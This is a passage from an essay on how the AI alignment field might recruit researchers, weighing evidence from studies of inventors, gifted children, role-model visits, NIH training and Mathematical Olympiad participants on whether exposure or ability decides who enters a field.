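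Part of the problem is that the field developed outside universities. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Forum, people must earn existing members' trust by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. Krueger wrote that some claims on LessWrong make established academics think its users are confident about things they know little about. In 2023, he asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, and a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

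Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so rediscover published methods. An expert whose work has been overlooked in this way may reasonably doubt that people in the field want their help.

Personal connections add to this impression. The field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, funders and friends are often the same people. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited a team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. This makes sense for a small team in a hurry, but it puts capable outsiders at a disadvantage even after they decide to apply. Transformer had little to gain from exaggerating, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is at the centre of the network the article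 criticises.

These are the impressions of a handful of people, and nobody has measured how many researchers the field's reputation puts off. The deterrent also seems to be weakening. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that student demand had pushed some academics in natural language processing to take up mechanistic interpretability. Even academics who avoid the alignment community may publish methods that it later uses.

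The right remedy depends on why someone is outside the field. People who have never encountered it need an introduction, and a letter to the right person might be enough. People put off by its reputation might respond better to a colleague they respect, a paper at a conference they attend, or a job in a university department. A large advertising budget would mainly help with the first group.

### Ability and willingness

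A test can show that someone can do a kind of work, but not that they would want to. Studies like these help estimate N × (1 − e), the number of capable people in the earlier model who have not been exposed, but they don't measure q, the share of those people who would enter if someone reached them.

According to UConn Today's *Free Admissions Tests Help More Poor Students Go to College*, Michigan's compulsory test increased the number of poor students identified as college-ready by nearly 50%, but the number who enrolled at four-year colleges rose by only 6%. If all the extra enrolment came from the newly identified students, they enrolled at roughly an eighth of the rate of those who were already scoring well.

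If a tenth of capable people are exposed, as in the earlier model, a ratio of one-eighth would mean the field is missing slightly more people than it has. The Michigan ratio is uncertain. According to Fordham Institute's *How mandatory college entrance exams affect matriculation*, Hyman estimated the effect on enrolment by comparing schools that already had a test centre with schools that did not. The new rule applied to both, so the comparison may understate its full effect.

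The ratio for alignment could be lower, because most people who do well at school already have some reason to want a degree. It could also be higher, because Michigan only gave its students a test, while a recruiter could offer a job.

Defenders of self-selection can also object that these studies count people as qualified if they pass a test, while alignment research may need persistence as well. A student who gives up on the exam because of a storm might also give up on a hard research problem. However, many of the missed students were poor, and the Florida children were seven or eight years old and depended on an adult to refer them, so their absence is better evidence about the people around them than about their persistence.

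## Whether exposure and mentorship or ability decide who enters a field

The children in Florida needed an adult to notice them. Adults choosing a career may also depend on the people around them, since few people aim for a job they have never seen anyone do. If entering a field depends mostly on contact with researchers, alignment has probably missed many people who would have joined, but if it depends mostly on ability and inborn interest, most people who would be good at the work may find it by themselves.

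Economists have studied this question most closely for inventors, because patents record who invented what. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked patents to tax returns by name, city and state. They matched 88% of the people named as inventors, about 1.2 million in all. To study childhood, they used the tax records of 16.4 million people born between 1980 and 1984, of whom 34,973 had become inventors by their early thirties. They also had test scores for about 430,000 New York City public school pupils, but only 452 of them became inventors.

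Among children whose parents were in the richest 1%, 8 in 1,000 became inventors, ten times the rate among children from families with below-median incomes. The gap was similar for highly cited patents, so it wasn't just due to trivial ones. The rate also rose by 22% between the 95th and 99th percentiles of family income. Few families in that range struggle to pay for education, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

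### How much early mathematics scores explain

In the New York sample, 1.93 in 1,000 children from the richest fifth of families became inventors, compared with 0.52 in 1,000 of the others. Bell and colleagues asked how much of this gap would remain if both groups had scored equally well in third-grade mathematics, at about age eight. They sorted the children into 20 bands by score and found the share of lower-income children in each band who became inventors. They then averaged these shares, weighting each band by the proportion of richer children who fell in it.

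If the lower-income group had scored as the richer children did, it would have had 0.96 inventors per 1,000. The difference in scores thus accounted for 0.44 of the gap of 1.41, or 31%. By eighth grade, it accounted for 48%. The share may have risen because poorer children's schools and surroundings caused them to fall behind, or because later tests measure lasting ability better. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations using their data on scores.

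The 31% describes a gap between two groups, not how much ability matters for one child. For example, third-grade scores explained only 2.4% of the gap between men and women, because girls and boys had almost the same scores. If each sex had the same share of strong pupils, scores would explain none of that gap, even if strong pupils were ten times as likely as weak ones to become inventors.

Math scores mattered a great deal among richer children but much less among others. Among children in the top 5% of scores, those from the richest fifth of families were more than twice as likely to become inventors as the rest. So mathematical talent seems to have helped mainly children who also had some other advantage.

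### Inventing what the neighbours invent

That other advantage could be better schools, more money, useful connections or inventors in the family. To isolate the effect of contact with inventors, Bell and colleagues looked at what people invented as well as whether they invented anything. The patent office sorts inventions into 445 narrow classes, with separate classes for modulators and oscillators, two kinds of electronic circuit.

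Of every 1,000 children whose fathers were inventors, 18 became inventors, compared with two of every 1,000 other children. Inherited talent could explain this gap, but it probably doesn't explain which fields the children chose. Bell and colleagues measured how closely patent classes were related by how often the same person had patents in both. Excluding fathers and children who had shared a patent, nearly 1 in 1,000 inventors' children had patents mainly in their father's class, but fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 had them in the most closely related class. If the children had only inherited talent, the difference would probably be smaller, since a talent for inventing modulators should also be useful for oscillators.

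The same pattern appeared outside the family. Children tended to invent in the classes where people in their father's industry or their home area held patents, and both associations were 85% weaker for the most closely related classes. Among people who lived in Boston as adults, those from Silicon Valley were especially likely to hold patents in computing, and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to hold patents in medical devices.

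Girls were more likely to become inventors if they grew up in an area with more female inventors, while the number of male inventors made no clear difference. Bell and colleagues estimate that if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones, the number of women inventing would rise by 164% and the gender gap in invention would shrink by 55%. These estimates are rough because no area in the data comes close to such equality.

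Better schooling can't easily explain these patterns. A good school might turn more of its pupils into inventors, but it would not steer them towards amplifiers rather than antennas, or steer only the girls that way in places where women design amplifiers. People who know an inventor may learn a particular skill, get an internship, find out that the job exists or see someone like themselves doing it. The patent data can't show which of these matters most.

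Inherited interests could still explain much of the overall difference between inventors' children and others. A child who inherits a love of electronics would be more likely to invent in many related classes, which would add to that difference without causing a jump in one narrow class. Leaving out patents shared with a parent, 13.7 in 1,000 inventors' children became inventors, about 12 more than among other children. The jump in the father's exact class accounts for only about 0.8 of those 12. Contact may also explain many of the others, since growing up with an inventor can make inventing seem a normal career, but genes, money and schools may explain them too.

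The narrow classes are therefore strong evidence that contact influences which of several neighbouring fields people choose, and weaker evidence that it makes people inventors at all. The first effect may matter more for alignment, because the field mostly needs people who would otherwise do mathematics, physics or another kind of machine learning.

Bell and colleagues tested the second effect with families that moved once during childhood. Among children who moved to an area with many inventors, those who arrived younger were more likely to become inventors. From this they estimate that about three quarters of the relationship between an area's patent rate and its children's later inventions is causal. Growing up in a place like Austin instead of one like New Orleans would raise a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%.

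This estimate assumes that families who move when a child is five do not differ in relevant ways from those who move when a child is fifteen. Earlier research on earnings supported the assumption by comparing siblings, who were different ages when their family moved. The same comparison for patents gave similar estimates, but patents are so rare that chance could explain them.

### Whether the missing inventors would have been good

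Evidence about who enters a field doesn't show how well the people who stayed out would have done. Obstacles might mainly stop mediocre people, while the most gifted get in regardless. In that case, the few inventors from disadvantaged groups should be better on average than other inventors, because the obstacles would have kept out their less able peers.

Bell and colleagues found no sign of this. Women, black and Hispanic inventors and those from lower-income families were about as likely as other inventors to have highly cited patents, and they earned no more. Whatever kept others from these groups out seems to have stopped potential star inventors as often as less able ones, as expected if many of them never thought of inventing as a career. Bell and colleagues call the potential stars who were kept out "lost Einsteins".

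Another possible explanation is that people who had cleared a higher bar were more talented than their colleagues but received less support or recognition after entering the field. Bell and colleagues accept that this kind of discrimination could produce the same figures. The comparison by race is imprecise because it uses only the inventors from New York schools.

"Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" estimates that the country would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from the bottom 80% of families invented at the same rate as white men from the top 20%. Exposure alone could be expected to add far fewer, since this scenario also removes every difference in schooling, wealth and interests. More contact between girls and female inventors is estimated to raise the number of female inventors by 164%. Women made up 18% of inventors born in 1980, so this would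 add about 30% to the total if the number of men stayed the same. Many of the additional women would also be leaving other useful work.

### Ability and parents' education in Finland

In Finland, children of the richest parents are about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the poorest, even though income inequality is low and university costs students little or nothing. To find out why, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) studied 1.45 million people, including 9,844 inventors, in *Parental Education and Invention*. Parents' income predicted invention much less well once they took parents' education into account. Only 6% of people had a parent with at least a master's degree, compared with 19% of male inventors and 24% of female inventors.

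Educated parents might also pass on more ability, so Aghion and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of education by using the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. People who lived closer were more likely to take a degree, and Finland opened several universities during the period, in places and years that depended partly on political chance. When a parent took a master's degree because a university was nearby, the child's chance of becoming an inventor rose by roughly three to five percentage points. This is a very large effect compared with the average chance of 0.7%, but it applies only to families in which distance decided whether a parent took the degree.

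These accidents of geography could not have changed anyone's genes, so upbringing must matter. But upbringing includes more than exposure to a career. An educated parent may help a child get better at mathematics, may choose a better school, or may earn more. Aghion and colleagues also found that parents' education mattered less after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s. This suggests that general schooling can replace some of what educated parents provide. The finding is harder to explain if contact with inventors is all that matters.

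The Finnish data also include a direct measure of ability. Most young men in Finland do military service, and in their first weeks they take an intelligence test that includes pattern puzzles. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016), an early draft of this research, compared several predictors of who became an inventor. The person's own education accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation, IQ for 16.8%, and everything else, including parents' income, for 1.5%.

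The 81.7% for education probably reflects ability in part, because clever people tend to stay in education longer. If so, the 16.8% for IQ understates how much IQ matters. But part of the 81.7% may also reflect exposure, because students meet researchers and find out about careers at university. The percentages also leave out whatever the predictors could not explain, which is probably a lot, given that most clever and highly educated people never patent anything.

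### An hour with a scientist

An experiment can separate exposure from ability more cleanly, because researchers assign the contact at random. In France, the L'Oréal Foundation sends women scientists into schools for an hour to talk about their work and about stereotypes of science. Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) tested these visits at 98 high schools around Paris, with the foundation's funding, in *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* They randomly chose half of the participating classes at each school for a visit. The sample had 19,451 students in grade 10 or the science track of grade 12, the last year of school.

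The visits raised the share of grade 12 girls who entered selective science and technology programmes the following autumn by 3.1 percentage points, from 11.0% without a visit. These programmes lead to France's most prestigious graduate schools. The visits also raised the share of girls who took male-dominated subjects, such as physics and computer science, by 3.4 points from 16.6%. The effects on boys were small enough to be due to chance, but so was the difference between the effects on boys and girls.

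Exam results did not improve, and the girls did not report liking science subjects more, but they thought better of scientific careers and were more interested in pursuing them. So the visits seem to have changed what girls wanted to do with the ability they already had. Nearly all of the effect on selective programmes came from girls above the median in mathematics, whose rate of entry rose by 6.5 percentage points from 19%.

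The visits did not affect which track grade 10 students chose for the next year. Breda and colleagues point out that girls already made up 47% of the general science track, which many strong students take by default because it keeps most options open. A role model may have more influence on a choice that commits someone to an unusual path.

The effect also depended on who visited. Of the 56 visitors, 35 worked for L'Oréal and 21 were doctoral students or postdocs. Visits from the company's employees raised entry to selective programmes by 5.4 points, while visits from the young researchers had no detectable effect. The employees had permanent jobs and higher pay, and they did more to improve girls' opinions of scientific careers. However, the visitors chose their schools from a list, and the employees chose private schools more often, so the two groups may have met somewhat different students.

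On average, one extra girl entered a selective programme for every 32 who had a visit. That is a good result for an hour's talk, but she was already on the science track and was choosing between existing programmes that her teachers could explain. She may also have taken a place from someone else, since selective programmes choose among their applicants. The results stop at enrolment, so they don't show how many of these girls became scientists.

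### Two or three years of research training

The closest parallel to an alignment fellowship is probably a training programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where young doctors did research under experienced scientists for two or three years. During the Vietnam War, the programme also counted as military service. Many doctors with little interest in research therefore applied to avoid being sent to the war, which makes the programme unusually useful for studying people who would not normally have volunteered.

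In *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019) followed 3,075 men who applied to an NIH training programme between 1965 and 1975. They used old index cards to identify who had come for interview, and compared men who joined the programme with similar men who passed the first round of selection but did not get a place. Those who trained at the NIH were more likely to start their careers in academic medicine and less likely to leave later for purely clinical work. They also published more, won more grants and were cited more. In a later version, Azoulay and colleagues report that the trainees were twice as likely to choose research.

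Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, was one of them. He said in 1998 that the programme "did not help [my career], it made it". He thought that without it he would have served in the Navy and then probably treated patients in New York.

The comparison may overstate the effect of the training. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe, but the NIH met applicants before choosing them, and its interviewers may have noticed promise or enthusiasm that the records don't show. Good mentors also often get good students, so part of the apparent effect of mentorship may come from the students' ability. Some of the rejected men may also have spent the next two years in the armed forces, which would have made it harder for them to start a research career.

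The kind of research the trainees went on to do is better evidence of teaching. The NIH had built its hospital with laboratories next to the wards, and doctors there learned to take a puzzle from a patient to the laboratory and bring the answer back. Its trainees kept working this way for the rest of their careers. A selection committee may well spot a doctor who will publish a lot, but it is less likely to spot one who will work in a style that was still uncommon elsewhere. As in the evidence from narrow patent classes, people took up the specific kind of work they had been close to.

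Training can raise a group's average output by leading more people to become researchers, even if it doesn't make each researcher better. Suppose 60 of 100 trainees became researchers, compared with 30 of 100 rejected applicants, and every researcher wrote 20 papers. The trainees would average 12 papers each and the rejected applicants six. The NIH programme changed how many people stayed in research, so some of its effect on publications must have come from this.

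According to Azoulay and colleagues, the training also led trainees to mentor more people who became successful researchers. If an alignment fellowship worked similarly, its first fellows would contribute more than their own research, because they would help relieve the shortage of mentors.

### Mentors who favour people like themselves

Mentors can also narrow a field. *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent* (Siniscalchi and Veronesi, 2026) mathematically models a profession in which established researchers decide who may join. In the model, men and women are equally productive on average, and researchers ignore candidates' sex. But researchers judge others by their own strengths, so a theorist overvalues theory. Some equally useful traits are also slightly more common in one sex than in the other. Under these assumptions, an initial male majority can be permanent. With figures chosen to match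 academic economics, women end up as about 20% of the profession.

A simpler version shows how this works. Suppose 80% of established researchers are theorists and 20% are experimenters, and each accepts only newcomers of their own kind. One hundred men and 100 women apply, all equally good. Fifty-five of the men and 45 of the women are theorists, and the rest are experimenters. If evaluators are assigned at random, the field accepts 53 men and 47 women. Of these 100 people, 80 are theorists, the same share as among established researchers, so the imbalance never corrects itself.

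Suppose every applicant gets a randomly chosen mentor, and half of those whose mentor takes the other approach switch to it. Most mentors are theorists, so many more experimenters than theorists switch.

| | Without mentors | With mentors |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted, on average | 100 | 118 |
| Women's share of those accepted | 47% | 49% |
| Experimenters accepted | 20 | 14 |

Mentoring gets more people into the field and brings the numbers of men and women closer together, but it leaves the field with fewer experimenters. Siniscalchi and Veronesi find the same trade-off in their full model, where women gain places largely by becoming more like the men already there, and the profession loses some of the useful traits that are more common among women.

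The real effect depends on how strongly people favour work like their own, and experienced researchers surely value some work that is different. But there is evidence that they favour similar work to some degree. Bocconi University's *Merit Is Not Enough* describes a study of over 40,000 research abstracts, in which academic selection committees were more likely to choose candidates whose research closely resembled a committee member's, regardless of the quality of the candidates' publications.

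Alignment may be especially prone to this, because researchers disagree about which work is useful and a small number of mentors choose many of the newcomers. John Wentworth, for example, considered the fellows who worked on theory noticeably stronger than the rest. Active search would not solve the problem if the same people did it, since they would tend to approach outsiders who think as they do. In the simple version above, the imbalance would disappear if half of the evaluators were experimenters, so having people from several research traditions choose whom to approach may help.

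### Whether exposure matters more than ability

These studies support the claim that exposure affects who enters a field, but not a general claim that it matters more than ability, because people usually need both. The French visits hardly changed weaker students' choices, and high mathematics scores did little to increase entry among New York children from poorer families.

Whether ability or exposure appears to matter more depends on which people one studies. Suppose one person in 100 has the ability to do a job, one in ten has been exposed to it, and the two are unrelated. In the general population, lack of ability rules out 99% of people and lack of exposure rules out 90%. Among people already known to have the ability, lack of exposure still rules out 90%, but lack of ability rules out nobody. Researchers who study all schoolchildren will therefore find that ability matters a great deal,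 while those who study mathematics postdocs may find that it hardly affects who enters alignment.

Most people the field would want to approach have already shown ability, so exposure probably does more to explain which of them enter than it does among schoolchildren. But exposure alone is not enough. About 86% of the French girls did not enter a selective science programme even after a visit. In the earlier alignment example, 95% of capable people exposed to the field did something else. Their interests, other offers and chances of getting a place may matter more than whether they had heard of the field.

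The balance between exposure and ability may also change after someone enters a field. Contact with researchers can show a person that a career exists, but doing the research still takes ability. The patent data suggest that people who lack contact would do about as well as other inventors. This implies that exposure selects poorly for ability, but ability could still matter to success. Research that followed gifted children for decades provides better evidence on how ability affects success.

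### When the entrants are adults and the field is new

Bell and colleagues studied the inventors around people during childhood, not those they met as adults. The earnings research they relied on found that moving to a better area helped children less the older they were when they moved, and that this decline levelled off at about 23. An adult who moves to San Francisco may therefore gain much less from living near alignment researchers than a child of inventors gains from growing up in Silicon Valley.

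The doctors at the NIH show that adults can still change course, but they spent years in the programme and were supervised. Azoulay and colleagues argue that a small setback can push people out of research early in their careers, and that researchers become less able to change direction as they get older. If they are right, this is another reason, besides short timelines, to approach doctoral students and postdocs first. Doctoral students and postdocs may also need less mentoring than a child would, though they have more to give up than a student choosing a degree.

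Alignment is such a small field that very few people have a parent, neighbour or colleague who works in it. The kind of contact that Bell and colleagues studied will therefore hardly ever happen by chance outside a few cities, universities and companies. People in the field have to arrange it, but this need not take many of them. The 56 French visitors gave about 290 talks in less than four months. On McAleese's figures, 56 alignment researchers would be less than a tenth of the field's technical workforce.

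A talk about alignment would probably achieve less than those visits did, because a newcomer has no obvious next step. The French girls could apply to established programmes a few weeks or months later, but a mathematician who enjoys the talk may find only a fellowship with many applicants and no post in their own department. The French doctoral students and postdocs got weak results, and many alignment researchers are also young and on short contracts. An older researcher with a secure job may therefore be more persuasive to people who have a good career to lose.

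## How well test scores and contests in youth predict later research

People outside the field have no alignment research to judge, so recruiters deciding whom to approach with a talk or trial project must rely on other signs of promise, such as a test score, a contest medal or a place on a strong doctoral course. Psychologists and economists have followed people with such distinctions for decades, long enough to see how many became researchers and how much they achieved.

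### The laureates Terman turned away

The first large study of this kind began in California in 1921. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, tested schoolchildren's intelligence and chose 1,528 with very high scores to follow into adulthood. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he tested and rejected did. William Shockley shared the physics prize for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won it for his work on subatomic particles. Alvarez was about 10 when he took the test and had a doctorate from the University of Chicago by the age of 25, according to Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*.

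Since the early 1990s, critics have often held these two cases against the study. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, instead attribute the lack of laureates in Terman's group to the rarity of Nobel Prizes and his very high cut-off. Suppose that one child in 500,000 wins a Nobel Prize in science, and that children above the cut-off are 100 times as likely to win one as the average child, so that each has one chance in 5,000. A group of 1,528 would then contain 0.3 winners on average, and about three times in four it would contain none. Terman's failure to find a laureate is therefore weak evidence against his test. But the two cases do show that a recruiter who considers only people above a very high score will turn away some of the best.

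### A college exam for twelve-year-olds

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. He had earlier persuaded a dean to admit 13-year-old Joseph Bates as an undergraduate, and later called him "student zero" of the study. Nature (2016) described the study, which had followed about 5,000 people over 45 years, as the longest-running current survey of its kind.

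Ordinary school tests are too easy to distinguish among very able children, most of whom score near the top. Stanley therefore gave them the SAT, the college entrance exam meant for students four or five years older. Lubinski and Benbow explain in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* that most of the children were invited to take it after scoring in the top 3% on a test their schools already gave. Few had been taught algebra, so they had to reason out what older students had learned in class.

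| Cohort | People | Years chosen | Age | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,188 | 1972–74 | 12–13 | SAT score in the top 1 in 100 for their age |
| 2 | 778 | 1976–79 | 12 | Top 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 501 | 1980–83 | 12 | Top 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,130 | 1992–97 | 12–14 | Top 3% on part of a school test |
| 5 | 714 | 1992 | 23–25 | First or second year of a top-ranked US graduate programme in mathematics, science or engineering |

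The study's name is slightly misleading, because children in the first three cohorts could qualify through either the mathematical or the verbal half of the exam. Children were invited based on their existing school scores, which is close to active search, although they still had to accept and show up.

### What the children went on to do

*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* reports on 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13 in the 1970s. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. The whole group had published 7,572 refereed articles and 85 books, and held 681 patents.

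The articles average 4.6 per person, but a minority must have written most of them. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that only 160 of 563 people from the second cohort (28%) had published a refereed article or obtained a patent by age 48. Of those 160, 65 had published in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 35 in biology or medicine.

Most of the high scorers could probably have done some kind of research but went into other work. Lubinski and Benbow object to calling this a loss, since society also needs able doctors, lawyers and administrators. They made the point mainly about women in the study, who entered mathematical careers less often than the men but earned a similar share of advanced degrees. A recruiter's list of high scorers will consist mostly of people who prefer other work.

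What high scorers go on to do also depends on the opportunities open to them. A note in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compares three American studies of children in the top 1%. In Terman's study, 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates. The figures were 30% and 5% among children tested in 1960, and 28% and 24% in the first two cohorts of Stanley's study. The men's rate hardly changed in half a century, while the women's rose sixfold, surely because universities and employers had begun to admit women on better terms. Someone who judged the test in 1950 by how many high-scoring girls went on to earn doctorates would have badly underrated it.

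### Differences within the top 1%

A study by Lubinski and Benbow is probably the best evidence that differences in ability still matter at the very top, contrary to the view that only character or luck matters above a certain level. They divided more than 2,300 people in the top 1% into four groups by their test scores at 13. More than 25 years later, those in the highest group were much more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a scientific publication, a patent or a very high income. Similar differences remained when researchers compared people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing.

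The gain from selecting higher scorers depends on the outcome, though. About 30% of children who scored at least 500 on one half of the SAT, the top 1 in 200, went on to earn a doctorate, compared with 50% of those who scored at least 700, the top 1 in 10,000. About 1% of all Americans earn one. The second group is 50 times as selective as the first, but its members were less than twice as likely to earn the degree. About three decades after the test, 7.5% of 320 people from the most selective cohort had tenure at a research-intensive university, as did 4.3% of 259 people in a similar group that Duke University found. These shares aren't far above the 4.1% in the top 1% as a whole, although that group had an extra decade to get tenure.

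So a recruiter gains a lot by looking within the top 1%, and rather less by narrowing the search further to the top 1 in 10,000. The exception would be a search for extraordinary people, whose achievements none of these outcomes measures well. Thousands of people get tenure each year, for example, and most of them don't transform their subject.

The researchers also arranged summer courses in which the children could learn a year of a school subject in three weeks, and some of the children entered university early. Lubinski and Benbow believe that enough help of this kind makes an outstanding career more likely. If they are right, early scores appear to predict later success partly because of the opportunities that high scorers then received.

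### Spatial ability, interests and hours

In the late 1970s, the 563 children from the second cohort also took tests of spatial ability, such as imagining how an object would look when rotated. The SAT doesn't measure this. Their later work matched the pattern of their abilities. Those who published in the humanities or social sciences had tended to be better with words than with shapes, while those with patents had tended to be better with shapes. People who published in science, engineering or mathematics had tended to do well on the math, verbal and spatial tests.

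Among the 160 people who had published or patented, SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variation in which of four fields they had contributed to, and spatial scores explained another 7.5%. That is impressive for tests taken 35 years earlier, though most of the variation remained unexplained. These figures measure how well the scores predicted people's fields, not whether they would publish or patent at all.

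In their review of the study's first 35 years, Lubinski and Benbow describe the children most likely to become scientists as having mathematical and spatial ability, enjoying investigation, and caring about theory for its own sake. The review uses a model from careers counselling in which a person stays in a job only if they are good enough for the employer to want to keep them and the job offers enough of what they want. Test scores are evidence about the first of these conditions. Lubinski (2025) accordingly describes the purpose of selection as finding those "most likely to persist with competence".

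People with nearly the same scores at 13 also differ widely in how hard they want to work. On average, men from the most selective cohort said they would work 53 hours a week in their ideal job, with a standard deviation of 12 hours. If the answers were normally distributed, about one in six would want to work more than 65 hours and another one in six fewer than 41.

These findings give some support to relying on self-selection, since choosing to enter a field is evidence of interest, unlike a test score. But recruiters can also ask about interests, as Lubinski and Benbow did with questionnaires.

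### Choosing at thirteen or at twenty-four

The fifth cohort consists of science graduate students whom leading departments had already admitted, so it shows how much a recruiter gains by waiting. Lubinski and colleagues compared 586 of them with 380 people from the top 1 in 10,000 when both groups were in their mid-thirties.

| Outcome by the mid-thirties | Top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 | Elite graduate students |
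|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including medicine and law | 52% | 78% |
| University teacher, engineer or scientist | 46% | 69% |
| At least one patent | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| Medical degree, income of at least $100,000, or tenure-track post at a top-50 university | 43% | 30% |

The graduate students were more likely to become researchers, while the gifted children did better on the broader measure of success. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many had tenure-track posts at the 50 leading universities. Among those who had such posts, the gifted children had advanced faster, with 22% already full professors, compared with 6.5% of the former graduate students. The group selected by one exam before the age of 13 was therefore about as successful as the group selected 11 years later on a much longer record.

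The lead in research careers lasted. The blog Infoproc (2019) summarises a later follow-up, in which about 20% of 605 graduate students had become eminent in science or technology after 25 years. Of 677 gifted 13-year-olds, about 10% had become eminent in any career after 35 years. Eminence meant something like a full professorship at a major research university or a senior executive post. About one person in a thousand in the general population reaches that level, by the blog's guess.

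The graduate students were presumably more successful in science mostly because they had already decided to pursue it. This is another reason for alignment recruiters to start with doctoral students, who also need little time to become useful. A recruiter who approached all 605 graduate students would have reached about 120 people who later became eminent, without having to guess which children would come to like research. But none of these students had yet shown any interest in moving to a new field, and some may have been too committed to their own to want to leave it.

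### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Each country can send up to six high-school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad every year. They attempt six problems worth seven points each, and slightly fewer than half win a bronze, silver or gold medal. The contest is useful for studying talent because students from all countries face the same problems.

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. They looked up who had earned a doctorate in mathematics, and counted each person's mathematical publications and citations up to 2015. The average participant had scored 16 points out of 42. Comparing people from the same country and allowing for the year they took part, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point went with:

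- a chance of a mathematics doctorate that was one percentage point higher;
- 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations;
- an extra 0.1 percentage points of chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour for leading researchers.

A score 11 points higher, or one standard deviation, would correspond to about a third more publications. This is partly because high scorers are more likely to become mathematicians at all. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones.

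The link was strongest for the most exceptional achievements. Agarwal and Gaule calculated that a gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. Fewer than a dozen people in the sample won one, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. If alignment depends on a few outstanding researchers, this is a better reason to look at medallists than any finding about average publications.

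As with the gifted children, most participants did not go into mathematical research. Only 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics, about a third of them from a top-ten department. Some of the others will have become physicists, programmers or doctors, whose work the mathematical databases leave out.

### Equal scores and unequal careers

Participants from low-income countries scored slightly better than those from rich ones. But among people with the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate and about half as likely to earn one from a leading department. Agarwal and Gaule report that this group also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. The publication figure comes from a log difference of 0.337, which corresponds to a gap of about 29%. People from middle-income countries fell in between.

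Poor universities and the need to earn money soon may explain the gap between medallists from poorer and richer countries. Agarwal (IMF, 2025) suggested that medallists from poorer countries may lack access to top universities, institutional support and international networks. Alternatively, students in poorer countries may enter mainly to win a university place and care less about mathematics itself, or they may train harder, so that the same score reflects less underlying ability. Agarwal and Gaule could not rule these explanations out, though they thought training was probably better in rich countries. They also found no sign that medallists from poorer countries had moved into other academic subjects or visible jobs in industry.

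If opportunity explains most of the gap, these people would be unusually good candidates for active search. They have a public record of ability, and a salary and a mentor might help them more than they would help a medallist already at Cambridge. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that participants as a group would have published about 10% more if those from poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones. This estimate covers only students who reached the Olympiad. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the participants and 64% of the gold medallists.

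An Olympiad score partly measures teaching, as the clustering of American contest winners in a few schools suggests. Calaway found that teachers who run mathematics clubs can produce exceptional students, and many able children have no such teacher. In a randomised trial, Gaule and a co-author found that the offer of an advanced course improved later Olympiad contestants' scores in one branch of mathematics. A recruiter can be fairly confident about someone with a gold medal but can infer little from the lack of one, particularly if the person's school or country never entered the contest. Each country can also send only six contestants, so the seventh-best student in China misses out, even though they might have won gold for almost any other country.

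### How many prize winners had been medallists

Whereas Agarwal and Gaule started with teenagers, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) starts with the most successful scientists and looks back at how many had won medals at any of the science Olympiads, which bring together about 1,000 leading students a year. Medallists accounted for 5% of the winners of major science prizes and 13% of the winners of mathematics prizes. They were ten times as likely to win a major prize as undergraduates at the world's ten leading universities.

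A thousand people a year is few enough to approach individually, which would cost about $500,000 a year at the $500 per approach assumed earlier. Few groups of that size can contain so many future prize winners. But 95% of the winners had not been medallists, so a field that recruited only from the Olympiads would have missed nearly all of them. A later version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, published through the Global Talent Fund, which supports young talent, emphasises how strong a signal the contests provide. The same data support both the strong signal and the 95% figure, and much of the recent argument about early talent comes from stressing only one of them.

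### The claim that early and adult elites are different people

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (*Science*, December 2025), Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, chess players and classical composers. They concluded that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are nearly 90% different people, and that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes meant to produce the best adult performers.

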